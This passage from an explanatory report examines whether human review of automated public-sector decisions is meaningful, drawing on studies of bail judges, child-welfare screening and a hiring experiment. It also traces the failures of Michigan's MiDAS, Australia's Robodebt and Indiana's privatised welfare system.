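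Authority requires both the legal power to reach a different result and working conditions that let an official use that power. If approving a refusal takes one click but overriding it requires a written justification and a manager's signature, she will override less often than she should, even if her job description gives her the authority to do so.

If the income rule is fixed, an official can correct a wrong figure in Joan's file but has no discretion to disregard a correct one. On a strict reading of the ICO's criteria, no review of such a case could ever be meaningful, however careful it was. A more sensible reading requires the official to have as much power as the law gives anyone at that stage. Even then, her involvement can be legally meaningful without helping Joan, because Joan's problem is the rule itself.

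A reviewer also needs to see the facts, not just the software's conclusion. An official who sees only "May income £1,400, limit £1,000, refuse" has no basis for disagreeing. If the screen also shows payments on 2 May and 30 May, she might notice the mistake. This is harder with a machine-learning score, because it may depend on hundreds of weighted inputs. British law therefore requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

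The official needs competence to see the two dates as a reason for doubt, which here means knowing how the software handles four-weekly pay. General training in how AI works would not teach her this. She needs to know the particular ways this system goes wrong, and the agency can teach her those only if somebody has collected them.

Neither list includes time, though the European Data Protection Supervisor names lack of time as one reason why reviewers may change nothing. Time is also the easiest element to measure. An agency can truthfully describe its staff as trained, informed and fully authorised, yet give them so many cases that they cannot use their training, information or authority.

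A Dutch court has applied the test to a company. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* recounts how four Uber drivers challenged the closure of their accounts after Uber's software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic. The burden of proof fell on the organisation, so a public agency that relies on human involvement would be wise to keep records that prove it.

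### An official who approves 200 cases a day

Suppose an official, Nadia Brook, has to approve the software's rent supplement refusals, and she approves 200 a day. If she works seven and a half hours with no breaks and no other work, she has two minutes and 15 seconds for each.

That sounds hopeless, but it depends on the cases. If a plain refusal takes one minute to check and a doubtful one takes 20, she can handle *h* doubtful cases a day as long as

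20*h* + (200 − *h*) ≤ 450

which allows 13. She could do the job properly if no more than 6.5% of the refusals needed investigation. With 20 doubtful cases she would need 580 minutes, and would have to skimp on something. A regulator therefore cannot judge her by the total alone, and needs to know how long a proper check takes and how many cases are doubtful.

Nadia also has to recognise which cases those are. With the right training and both paydays on the screen, she can spot the problem in Joan's file in a minute, but that would not be enough for a file like Colin's, where nothing looks doubtful. She would have to phone him, and at 200 cases a day she cannot phone everyone whose file looks straightforward.

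Her record of overrides does not show on its own whether her involvement is meaningful either. If she approves 4,000 refusals in a month and changes none, the software may be excellent or she may not be reading the files. If an independent audit found that 2% of those refusals were wrong on the facts in the file, she would have missed all 80 errors, which would be strong evidence that her involvement was a formality. Without such an audit, the agency would have only her signature and the time each file was open as evidence of her review.

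Suppose an official looks closely at 20 files and approves the automated refusals in the other 180 as a batch. Under the ICO's draft guidance, those 180 are automated decisions, however carefully she reviewed the 20. In the EU, they are unlawful unless a law authorises automated decisions of this kind, with safeguards. In Britain, they are lawful if the agency offers the four safeguards and has used no special category data. Refusals of a disability benefit would almost certainly involve health data, so the stricter conditions for special category data would apply. In Canada, the agency would have broken the rule that a person makes the final decision in a Level III project.

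These differences affect how honest an agency can be about Nadia's job. Where the law bans automated decisions, or requires a person to make them, an agency has a strong reason to keep her signature on every letter and call it review. Britain's approach weakens that incentive because the agency can admit that software decides and move Nadia to the cases that claimants dispute. She would then have time to phone people. The drawback is that somebody like Colin, who is in hospital when the letter arrives, gets no review until he is well enough to ask for one.

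British ministers can also change the test. Under the *Data Protection Act 2018* they can make regulations that define when human involvement in law-enforcement decisions does or does not count as meaningful, and the UK GDPR gives them the same power over other decisions, including those about benefits. A minister could use it to set a minimum time for each case, or to declare that approvals like Nadia's are enough. Either change would need a vote in Parliament.

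## Whether human reviewers catch unfair decisions

Nadia Brook, who approves 200 refusals a day, could meet every legal test of meaningful involvement without helping claimants. Those tests cover whether she has the authority, competence and information to change a result, but not whether the results she changes were wrong.

### What an override has to achieve

Suppose software refuses 1,000 rent supplement claims and 50 of the refusals are wrong. Three officials each review all 1,000.

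| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals overturned | Wrong decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Intervenes often | 80 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Intervenes selectively | 40 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

The official who frequently overrides the software looks conscientious, but she leaves more wrong decisions in place than the colleague who accepts everything it decides. She overrides 8% of the refusals and catches three in five of the software's mistakes.

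Let e be the share of results that are wrong, c the share of wrong results that a reviewer overrides, and f the share of right results that she overrides. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

To correct more errors than she introduces, a reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong result as a right one when 5% of results are wrong. When half are wrong, she only has to be more likely to override a wrong one. A reviewer who improved a bad system's results may therefore do harm after the agency replaces it with a good one, even if her judgement has not changed.

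This count gives every mistake equal weight. If wrongly refusing a claim does twice as much harm as wrongly paying one, the official who intervenes often does more good than harm, because her 30 corrections outweigh her 50 mistaken awards. This argument is weaker for bail or child protection, where a mistake in either direction can ruin someone's life.

Overrides also have to be even across groups. Suppose the 50 wrong refusals fall equally on two ethnic groups, and the selective official corrects 24 in one group and 6 in the other. That leaves one wrong refusal in the first group and 19 in the second, a disparity that was not in the software's decisions. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) cites research by Albright that found a similar effect in bail decisions. When judges departed from the recommendations,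 the racial gap was wider than under either the recommendations alone or the judges' own earlier decisions.

Calculating c and f requires knowing which results were wrong, and agencies rarely know that. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating test cases with known answers.

### Professionals who knew the software was biased

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and, in a second task, decided how much to give back to a lender whose money they had tripled. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well.

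The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third decided alone, a third saw grades from a fair model and a third saw grades from a generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told everyone who used the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

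The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Those who decided without a model favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared among those who used the fair model, while those who used the discriminatory model favoured men and also disadvantaged Italian applicants.

This was not because people obeyed the software. Even when two applicants were two grades apart, such as a plus against a minus, the professionals chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues call this tendency to disregard a machine's advice algorithm aversion, and say they did not observe automation bias.

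So a high override rate is poor evidence of independent judgement. These professionals rejected much of the software's advice, but its bias still affected whom they chose, and they earned no more than colleagues who received no advice.

Before the experiment, 60% of participants said they preferred German applicants, though Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians tended to prefer Italians. These preferences also influenced their choices, as much with a model as without one. In later interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted to know when they should override a recommendation and whether their past choices had been right.

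The experiment has limits as evidence about government because the participants were not officials and the applicants stood to gain or lose only a few euros. More importantly, the professionals saw the same characteristics that the generic model used, so they could not add context it lacked. The experiment tested whether people filter out a bias they have been warned about, but it could not test whether an official would have found out that Colin was in hospital.

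### When officials defer to software

Gaudeul and colleagues note that some researchers studying automation bias find that people ignore good advice from machines, while others find that people accept bad advice blindly, or at least when it suits what they already believe.

That last qualification may explain much of the disagreement. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) use the term "selective adherence" in their work on public-sector decisions, and Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) report that front-line officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. If officials generally behave this way, review is weakest when the software's bias matches the official's own. An official who thinks people who miss appointments are unreliable will quickly confirm Colin's sanction but would look much harder at a recommendation to excuse him.

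Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a risk score to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, a software fault caused the screen to display some wrong scores. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) summarises a study of this period by De-Arteaga and colleagues. They found that the score influenced staff, whose decisions moved closer to it after the tool was introduced, but that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong.

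Besides seeing the score, these officials had read the allegation and could look up the same family records that the tool used, so a wrong score could conflict with other information they had. Nadia would have nothing to compare the software's conclusion with if that was all she saw.

Evidence from hiring outside government is less encouraging. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that hiring managers with high override rates made worse hires overall. An employer can discover this by seeing how its hires perform, but it can't see how rejected applicants would have performed. Angelova and colleagues had to solve the same problem to study bail.

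### What 62 bail judges added to an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. In each case, the judge saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ended. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

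A direct comparison of misconduct rates would mix up skill with strictness, because a judge who releases only the safest defendants will see little misconduct. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

ΔM = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of the 80 miss court or are arrested, a misconduct rate of 16.25%. If the algorithm had released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores, and 11 of them had missed court or been arrested, the rate would have been 13.75%. The judge's discretion would have added 2.5 percentage points to the misconduct rate.

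The number 11 is an estimate because some of those 80 people were in jail, as in the New York bail simulation. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. A few judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. Angelova and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate of each judge's defendants against that judge's release rate, which gave a line. The point where the line reaches 100% release estimates how the whole group would behave if free. They repeated this for a range of risk scores.

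On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than random selection of defendants would have, although the 69% figure is imprecise.

The judges may have done worse than chance at deciding whom to release. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested, while the estimated rate for all defendants, including the jailed ones, was only 14.7%. If that estimate is right, the judges on average jailed safer people than they released. The main finding held when the researchers counted only violent arrests, and when they looked at defendants of different races separately.

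The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They did not override it more or less often than their colleagues, and they treated the facts in the risk score in much the same way. They differed in how they used everything else:

- The weaker judges were harsher towards defendants with no phone number or an out-of-state address, although neither said much about risk. They were more lenient towards defendants with warning signs that did predict misconduct, such as a threat to a victim.
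- The weaker judges set money bail more often, by about 10 percentage points, without reliable information on what a defendant could pay. The stronger ones more often required drug or alcohol treatment, or supervision.
- After a hearing about someone arrested for serious violence while on release, the weaker judges became more likely to jail unrelated defendants with low risk scores.

Judges who were better at predicting misconduct tended to produce smaller racial gaps among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. In a survey, the less accurate judges put far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate ones put far more on mental health, substance abuse and money.

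Judges' skill was hard to predict from their CVs. Years of experience and a law degree made no clear difference, although former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. But a judge's performance relative to the algorithm in the first half of their cases was a good guide to their performance in the second half.

This is strong evidence against assuming that an experienced official will improve on a recommendation. It is weaker evidence about what judges could do with more time, because they generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and in which they typically asked the defendant nothing. Nadia's job is much closer to this than to a proper hearing.

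Bail decisions also have only one lawful aim, and a later event shows whether the judge achieved it, but nothing that happened later would show that Colin's sanction was unfair.

### Two comparisons in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool uses records from the courts, the jail, child welfare and other county services to give each report of child neglect a score from 1 to 20. The current version predicts whether a court will remove the child from home within two years. Staff make the final decision in every case, but an investigation is the default for the highest scores, and a supervisor has to approve any decision not to start one.

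The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) warns that an unfair "high risk" flag can lead to a child being placed in foster care and a long custody fight for the parents.

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. They assumed that the county would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more, and compared the result with what staff did. The county later gave them better data, so the figures below come from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

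| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, 2016–18 (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool, 2015–16 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The size of the first gap depends partly on the cut-off, but in the original data the tool alone produced a wider gap than staff at every cut-off from 10 to 20.

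To find out how staff had narrowed the gap, the researchers watched and interviewed 13 of them. Many thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services, which was more common among Black families. They also complained that it left out what the caller had reported. In one case the tool gave a family the maximum score of 20, which the caseworker thought was largely due to the family's many earlier contacts with the county. The caseworker wanted to drop the report because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would achieve nothing.

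Some staff said they deliberately took into account racial bias in who gets reported. Others said they never considered race and that the narrower gap was a side effect of looking at each family's situation. This is the best evidence so far that fairness needs someone who knows the context.

Cheng and colleagues first reported that the tool alone would have been correct for 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for the staff. With the corrected data, the tool's figure fell to 48.4% and the staff's rose to 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

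For these percentages, the researchers counted an investigation as correct if the child later went into foster care or somebody soon reported the family again. Nobody re-examined the cases, and staff told the researchers that neither outcome was a good sign of abuse.

Rittenhouse and colleagues examined 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 to see whether the tool had changed what staff were already doing. Before the tool, reports about Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. The tool narrowed that gap by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same risk score and similar allegations, the gap had been 6.4 points, and the tool narrowed it by almost half.

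Giving staff the tool made their decisions more equal, even though the tool's recommendations were more unequal than the staff's decisions. An invented example shows how both results can be true.

Suppose the county receives 100 reports about Black children and 100 about white children, and the tool rates 50 of the reports about Black children and 30 of those about white children as high risk. Without the tool, staff investigate 80% of the high-risk reports about Black children, 60% of those about white children, and 30% of all other reports. With the tool's default in place, they investigate 80% of the high-risk reports in both groups.

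| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, investigating every high-risk report | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Staff without the tool | 55 | 39 | 16 |
| Staff with the tool | 55 | 45 | 10 |

In this example, the staff had been missing high-risk white families, and the default made them treat families with the same score more equally. Something like this seems to have happened in Allegheny County. The change was largest among reports with the highest scores, where the racial gap in investigations fell by 6.0 points, or about 65%.

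So the gap narrowed when staff used the tool, but would have widened if the tool had replaced them. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the tool alone purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. But this is the comparison that matters to a government considering whether to remove people from such decisions.

### What remains in dispute

The two groups still disagree about how much credit the tool deserves. Stapleton and colleagues' figures show a gap of 7.8 points in the year and a half before the tool and 7.1 afterwards, a much smaller change than Rittenhouse and colleagues found over a longer period. (One team counted children and the other counted reports, which also affects the numbers.)

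Cheng and colleagues add that the county introduced the tool everywhere at once, while other policies were changing, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Rittenhouse and colleagues answer that the racial gap was not already shrinking before 2016. They also used reports of abuse as a comparison, since the law requires the county to investigate those whatever the score. The racial gap in removing children from home fell by about half relative to that comparison, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker. The overall narrowing of the gap in investigations faded in later years but lasted among the reports with the highest scores.

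Two of the later study's three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped develop the tool. Their involvement is a reason for other teams to repeat the work, though it doesn't justify dismissing the study.

Critics also object to how the gap narrowed. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) attributed the smaller difference in cases opened to an increase in cases on white children. NCCPR (2019), a group that campaigns against unnecessary child removals, replied that the county was celebrating because it had put more white families under supervision. Equal treatment is not an improvement if it means investigating more people needlessly, just as an agency gains nothing by stopping more correct payments in Group Y to match Group X.

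Rittenhouse and colleagues' figures on mistakes partly answer this objection. The table gives each kind of mistake as a share of all neglect reports.

| | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped, but a child went into foster care within six months: white | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Dropped, but a child went into foster care within six months: Black | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigated, but no allegation confirmed: white | 21.7% | 17.8% |
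| Investigated, but no allegation confirmed: Black | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Both kinds of mistake became less common in both groups, which would not have happened if staff had just investigated more white families at random. But these measures rely on the county's later decisions about which allegations to confirm and which children to remove. If investigators were biased against some families, that bias would count as accuracy in the table.

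Findings also differ on whether the tool made staff more consistent. The county's 2019 summary found no sign that it had, based on 11 people who had handled many reports. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 29 people over a longer period and found that the racial gaps in their decisions varied less from person to person after the tool arrived.

Randomised trials elsewhere suggest that a score can help staff without widening racial gaps. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised child-protection workers' access to a score and found that access reduced racial differences in investigations of low-risk children. Rittenhouse and colleagues caution that only 4% of the children in that system were Black. They add that fewer children went to hospital with injuries when workers had the score, perhaps because it freed staff to concentrate on other details of the allegations.

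*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and offered more services, and fewer families had new reports of maltreatment. The study found no evidence of wider racial gaps.

Both trials compared staff who had a score with staff who did not. Neither included a group of families whose cases were decided by the score alone, so the trials support giving officials a tool but provide no evidence for removing the officials.

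### When review is more than confirmation

The reviewers who did well had relevant information that the software lacked. Allegheny's staff knew the details of the allegation, and the best bail judges made good use of facts about mental health and money. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could add only their own preferences. To catch unfair decisions, Nadia would need time to phone people like Colin.

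Extra information is not enough, because the weaker judges also had it and used it badly. Feedback on how their decisions turned out might have taught them which facts mattered, but few systems provide it. Before Allegheny introduced its tool, its call screeners did not learn what happened to the families they had investigated or dropped. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and guidance on when to override.

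How easily staff can override a score also matters, but the evidence conflicts. Cheng and colleagues warn that defaults such as Allegheny's may discourage staff from disagreeing with the score when they should. Yet the racial gap fell most where the default was strongest and staff needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Perhaps the default helped because staff had been especially inconsistent about high-risk families, so holding staff to the score prevented more bad overrides than good ones.

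For benefits, a sensible version would require extra effort only for refusals, since they are the harmful result. Nadia could approve a payment with one click, but to confirm a refusal she would have to record what she had checked. This would slow her down, and if the agency still expected 200 decisions a day, she would soon be entering the same sentence for every refusal.

An agency can find out whether review is working by re-examining a sample of cases. Suppose a reviewer named Nadia sees 4,000 refusals in a month, upholds 3,900 and overturns 100. An independent team then checks all 100 overturned refusals and a random 200 of those she upheld, and phones the claimants to ask about anything missing from the file. It finds that 60 of the overturned refusals were real mistakes and 40 were correct. It also finds that 4 of the 200 upheld refusals were wrong, which suggests about 78 wrong refusals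 among the 3,900 she upheld.

Nadia's review reduced the number of wrong decisions from about 138 (60 + 78) to about 118 (78 + 40), but she missed more than half of the software's mistakes. The team could repeat the calculation for each ethnic group, although it would need a larger sample for reliable results. Ben Green, a critic of human oversight policies, wants agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before they rely on it.

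Angelova and colleagues suggest that agencies could teach weaker reviewers what the best ones do, and restrict overrides by those who don't improve. This is appealing in principle, because a rule that suits the best tenth of judges will not suit the rest. But even with at least 100 cases for every judge, their estimates were generally too imprecise to rate individuals reliably. Most benefits offices would have the same problem. They could learn whether their reviewers help overall, and which kinds of override tend to be mistakes, long before they could confidently tell whether one reviewer was better than another.

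## What happened when staff were taken out of benefit decisions

Both child-protection trials kept officials involved, but three governments have come close to doing without them in benefit decisions. Michigan let software decide that people had committed unemployment fraud, Australia let software raise debts against people who had claimed benefits, and Indiana replaced local caseworkers with a website and call centres. All three programmes went badly, but each government changed other things at the same time, so it takes some care to work out how much of the damage came from removing staff.

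### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided unemployment fraud cases by itself from October 2013 to August 2015. It ran on fixed rules in code, which the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency supplied and a contractor programmed. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* describes how a case went through it:

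1. The software compared the wages that employers reported with the weeks for which people had claimed benefits, and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the person a questionnaire, with ten days to answer online or 14 on paper.
3. If no answer came, it recorded that the person had knowingly misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers had the same effect, even if the person also indicated that any false information was unintentional.
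4. It issued notices demanding the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times as much.
5. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment. The agency could then take tax refunds and, after that, part of the person's wages.

Fraud requires intent, and the software had no way to establish it. In effect, it treated silence as a confession.

Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case because a former employer had objected that she quit her job, and the software posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not answer it. (She later admitted that she had been deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits.) A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

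Staff also decided some fraud cases and could have reached the same result. They used the same decision trees as the software, and those trees required a finding of fraud against anyone who did not reply in time.

### How many of the findings were wrong

The agency later re-examined its findings, starting with those that the computer had made alone. It overturned 20,965 of the first 22,427, according to the Associated Press (2017). The 93% error rate that people usually quote for MiDAS comes from this batch. Kohl, in *Automated Stategraft*, applies that rate to more than 60,000 findings, but the final rate was lower. The table gives the results for findings that nobody had appealed, from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

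| Who made the finding | Findings re-examined | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency overturned 43,928 findings in total, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. If the first 22,427 findings are among the 40,195 made by computer alone, the agency reversed only about three-quarters of the others.

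In most reversals, the agency's reviewers concluded that the claimant had received too much money but had not intended fraud. The claimant still had to repay the benefits, but did not have to pay a penalty several times as large.

On these figures, the agency reversed findings made by the computer alone about twice as often as findings that also went to an investigator. The investigators may well explain part of the difference, since they could ask people what they had meant to do. But the agency did not assign cases at random, so the cases that reached an investigator may have been stronger from the start, or harder to decide. The figures also leave out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals, and people with good evidence may have been more likely to appeal.

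"Staff involvement" could also be minimal. In Cahoo's case, an examiner had opened the file, but the finding rested on the unanswered questionnaire. Claimants alleged that the staff who took over fraud decisions after August 2015 used no more discretion than the software had, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*.

Even if the investigators deserve all the credit, 44% is a dreadful result for decisions in which a person took part. An earlier count helps to explain it. By May 2017 the agency had re-examined 14,454 findings with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists the reasons:

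- In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed.
- In 15%, reviewers contacted the claimant and learned something new.
- In 7.5%, the agency had received relevant information after the original decision.
- In 5%, there had been no overpayment at all.
- In the remaining 0.5%, the state's appeals body had sent the case back.

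Excluding the averaging cases, the agency would have reversed about 1,900 of the remaining 9,500 findings, or one in five. So the largest source of error was the averaging rule, which the agency applied even when staff were involved.

The reviewers reversed averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers often failed to do. Some claimants whose cases were reversed may therefore have been working in weeks for which they claimed benefits, so the reversal rate may overstate how many were innocent. The agency was still wrong to accuse them of fraud without evidence.

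### Eight weeks of income that never existed

Averaging also caused most of the false debts in Australia. Suppose Tessa Lund, who builds film sets, works for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter at $2,600 a week, earning $13,000, and then has no work for eight weeks. She claims $300 a week for those eight weeks and truthfully reports no earnings. Her employer reports only her total for the quarter.

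The software divides $13,000 by 13 and assumes that she earned $1,000 every week. She appears to have hidden $8,000 in earnings over the eight weeks when she had no work. If anyone earning $1,000 a week is ineligible, the agency will demand back all $2,400 of her benefits. With Michigan's fourfold penalty of $9,600, she would owe $12,000, nearly as much as she earned in the quarter.

If a person earns a total of *W* and works in *k* of *n* weeks, the income that averaging invents for the other weeks is

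*W* × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

For Tessa this is 13,000 × 8/13 = 8,000. For someone who works every week it is zero, so testing on people with steady jobs would not reveal the error. The invented income grows as work becomes less regular, and people with irregular work are the most likely to need benefits between jobs.

Averaging also understates Tessa's income by $1,600 in each week she worked, so her total for the quarter is correct. But the two errors don't cancel in the benefits calculation, because she claimed nothing in the weeks she worked.

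Australia's version often spread wages over a tax year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that this is especially misleading for students, because the Australian tax and academic years differ. Someone who studies on a benefit until December and starts a full-time job in January earns nothing in the first half of the tax year, but averaging assigns half of their wages to those months.

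Anyone could have learned which weeks Tessa had worked by asking her, but a better rule would have protected her without any official. She claimed nothing for five of the 13 weeks and could have earned the whole $13,000 in those five, so the total is no evidence that she hid anything. If she had claimed for all 13 weeks and reported no earnings, the same total would show that she had left out earnings. Software could check every flagged claim for this difference and request weekly wages from the employer wherever the total leaves room for doubt.

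Averaging is sometimes the right method. Joan lost her rent supplement because of a month with two paydays, and averaging her income would have prevented that. A rent supplement for people on low pay should depend on what they usually earn. But unemployment benefit is for the particular weeks when someone has no work, and an average hides which weeks those were.

### Which steps Robodebt removed

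Robodebt is the common name for a scheme that Australia's federal government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. It changed how the Department of Human Services turned discrepancies between people's declared income and their tax records into debts, though comparing the two was not new. The table is based on the findings of a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, as reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

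| Step | Earlier process | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | About 20,000 files a year, with the largest discrepancies and strongest signs of overpayment | 866,857 possible overpayments from three past years, with later years added |
| Contacting the person | An officer checked the file and asked about the discrepancy | A letter told the person to explain it online |
| Finding out when wages were earned | An officer required the employer to give details | The person had to find the evidence, for periods up to five years earlier |
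| Averaging | In limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement | Automatic, unless the department accepted other information |

By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, the same number as the files it used to review in a year. Keeping the old checks at that pace would have taken about 50 times as many officer hours, and avoiding that work was central to the plan. The designers deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters, and the department told its officers to direct people to the website.

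As in Michigan, people who did not reply were least able to avoid a false result. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could have predicted that most would not respond. It wrote to the addresses it held, although some people had left the benefits system years before. Its website had told claimants they needed to keep payslips for only six months.

Replying could leave people owing just as much. The letter asked them to confirm how much an employer had paid them, and many did so because the total for the year was correct. Nobody warned them that the system would average that total and use the result to raise a debt. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online process, had debts based on averaging.

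The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Australian law based benefits on what people earned each fortnight, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would stay the same. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was no meaningful human intervention in calculating debts or notifying people during the first online phase. In all, the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023).

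Removing staff explains only part of the failure, because the scheme began with people in it. Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, lists a manual process in 2015 as the scheme's first version. Staff handled those cases, but if nobody replied, they too relied on the tax office's figures to raise a debt. Staff who have to follow a bad rule offer little protection against it, as Michigan also found. But while officers had to contact people and employers before claiming a debt, the department could pursue only a limited number of cases. Automation removed that limit, and the department applied the bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people.

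Staff can also warn of problems with a system even if they do not review each decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, Michigan's director had the automatic fraud findings switched off after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. But that was nearly two years after the system started, and a senior official testified that the agency had ignored his earlier advice against the system's decision trees. In Australia, newspapers were full of reports of false debts by January 2017. The commission thought the government should have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically then. Ministers defended it instead, and it ran for almost three more years.

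The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, none of which would require an official to check every automated decision. It asked for a clear way for affected people to seek review, published rules that independent experts could examine, and a body to audit automated systems. It also wanted the agency to consult front-line staff about new programmes and respond to their feedback. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's view that a trustworthy system must have "human agency at its centre". These proposals would give people control over the rules and a role after the decision, but would still allow software to make the decision.

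### What Indiana's caseworkers had been doing

Indiana's programme is better evidence of cause and effect because only part of the state switched to it. In December 2006 the state gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help run its benefits system. People would apply and renew online or by phone, and about 1,500 of the agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres.

The state still made the final decision on eligibility, but families lost a local caseworker who knew them and guided them through the forms. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes the replacement system, in which each task went into a computerised queue and callers spoke to a different person each time. The system often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the notices that followed did not identify the mistake. By early 2009 the system had lost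 nearly 283,000 documents.

Colin's burst appendix was invented, but court papers from a later case describe a woman with a similar problem. She had terminal cancer and missed a renewal interview because she was in hospital. She rang the call centre to explain, but still lost her health cover and then her food aid.

IBM's system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. The state stopped the expansion in January 2009 because of the problems, with 33 counties still using caseworkers. Wu and Meyer compared the change in the number of recipients in counties that switched with the change in those that did not. This matters because a recession was pushing numbers up everywhere. For example, if food-aid recipients rose from 1,000 to 1,020 in a county that switched and from 1,000 to 1,200 in one that did not, the system would have made the number 15% lower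 than it would otherwise have been.

The comparison assumes that the two sets of counties would otherwise have followed the same path. They differed in size and poverty, but their food-aid numbers had moved together for 18 years before the change. (Wu and Meyer left the two most populous counties out of the comparison because they were so unlike the rest.)

| Programme | Effect after one year | Effect four years after the system ended |
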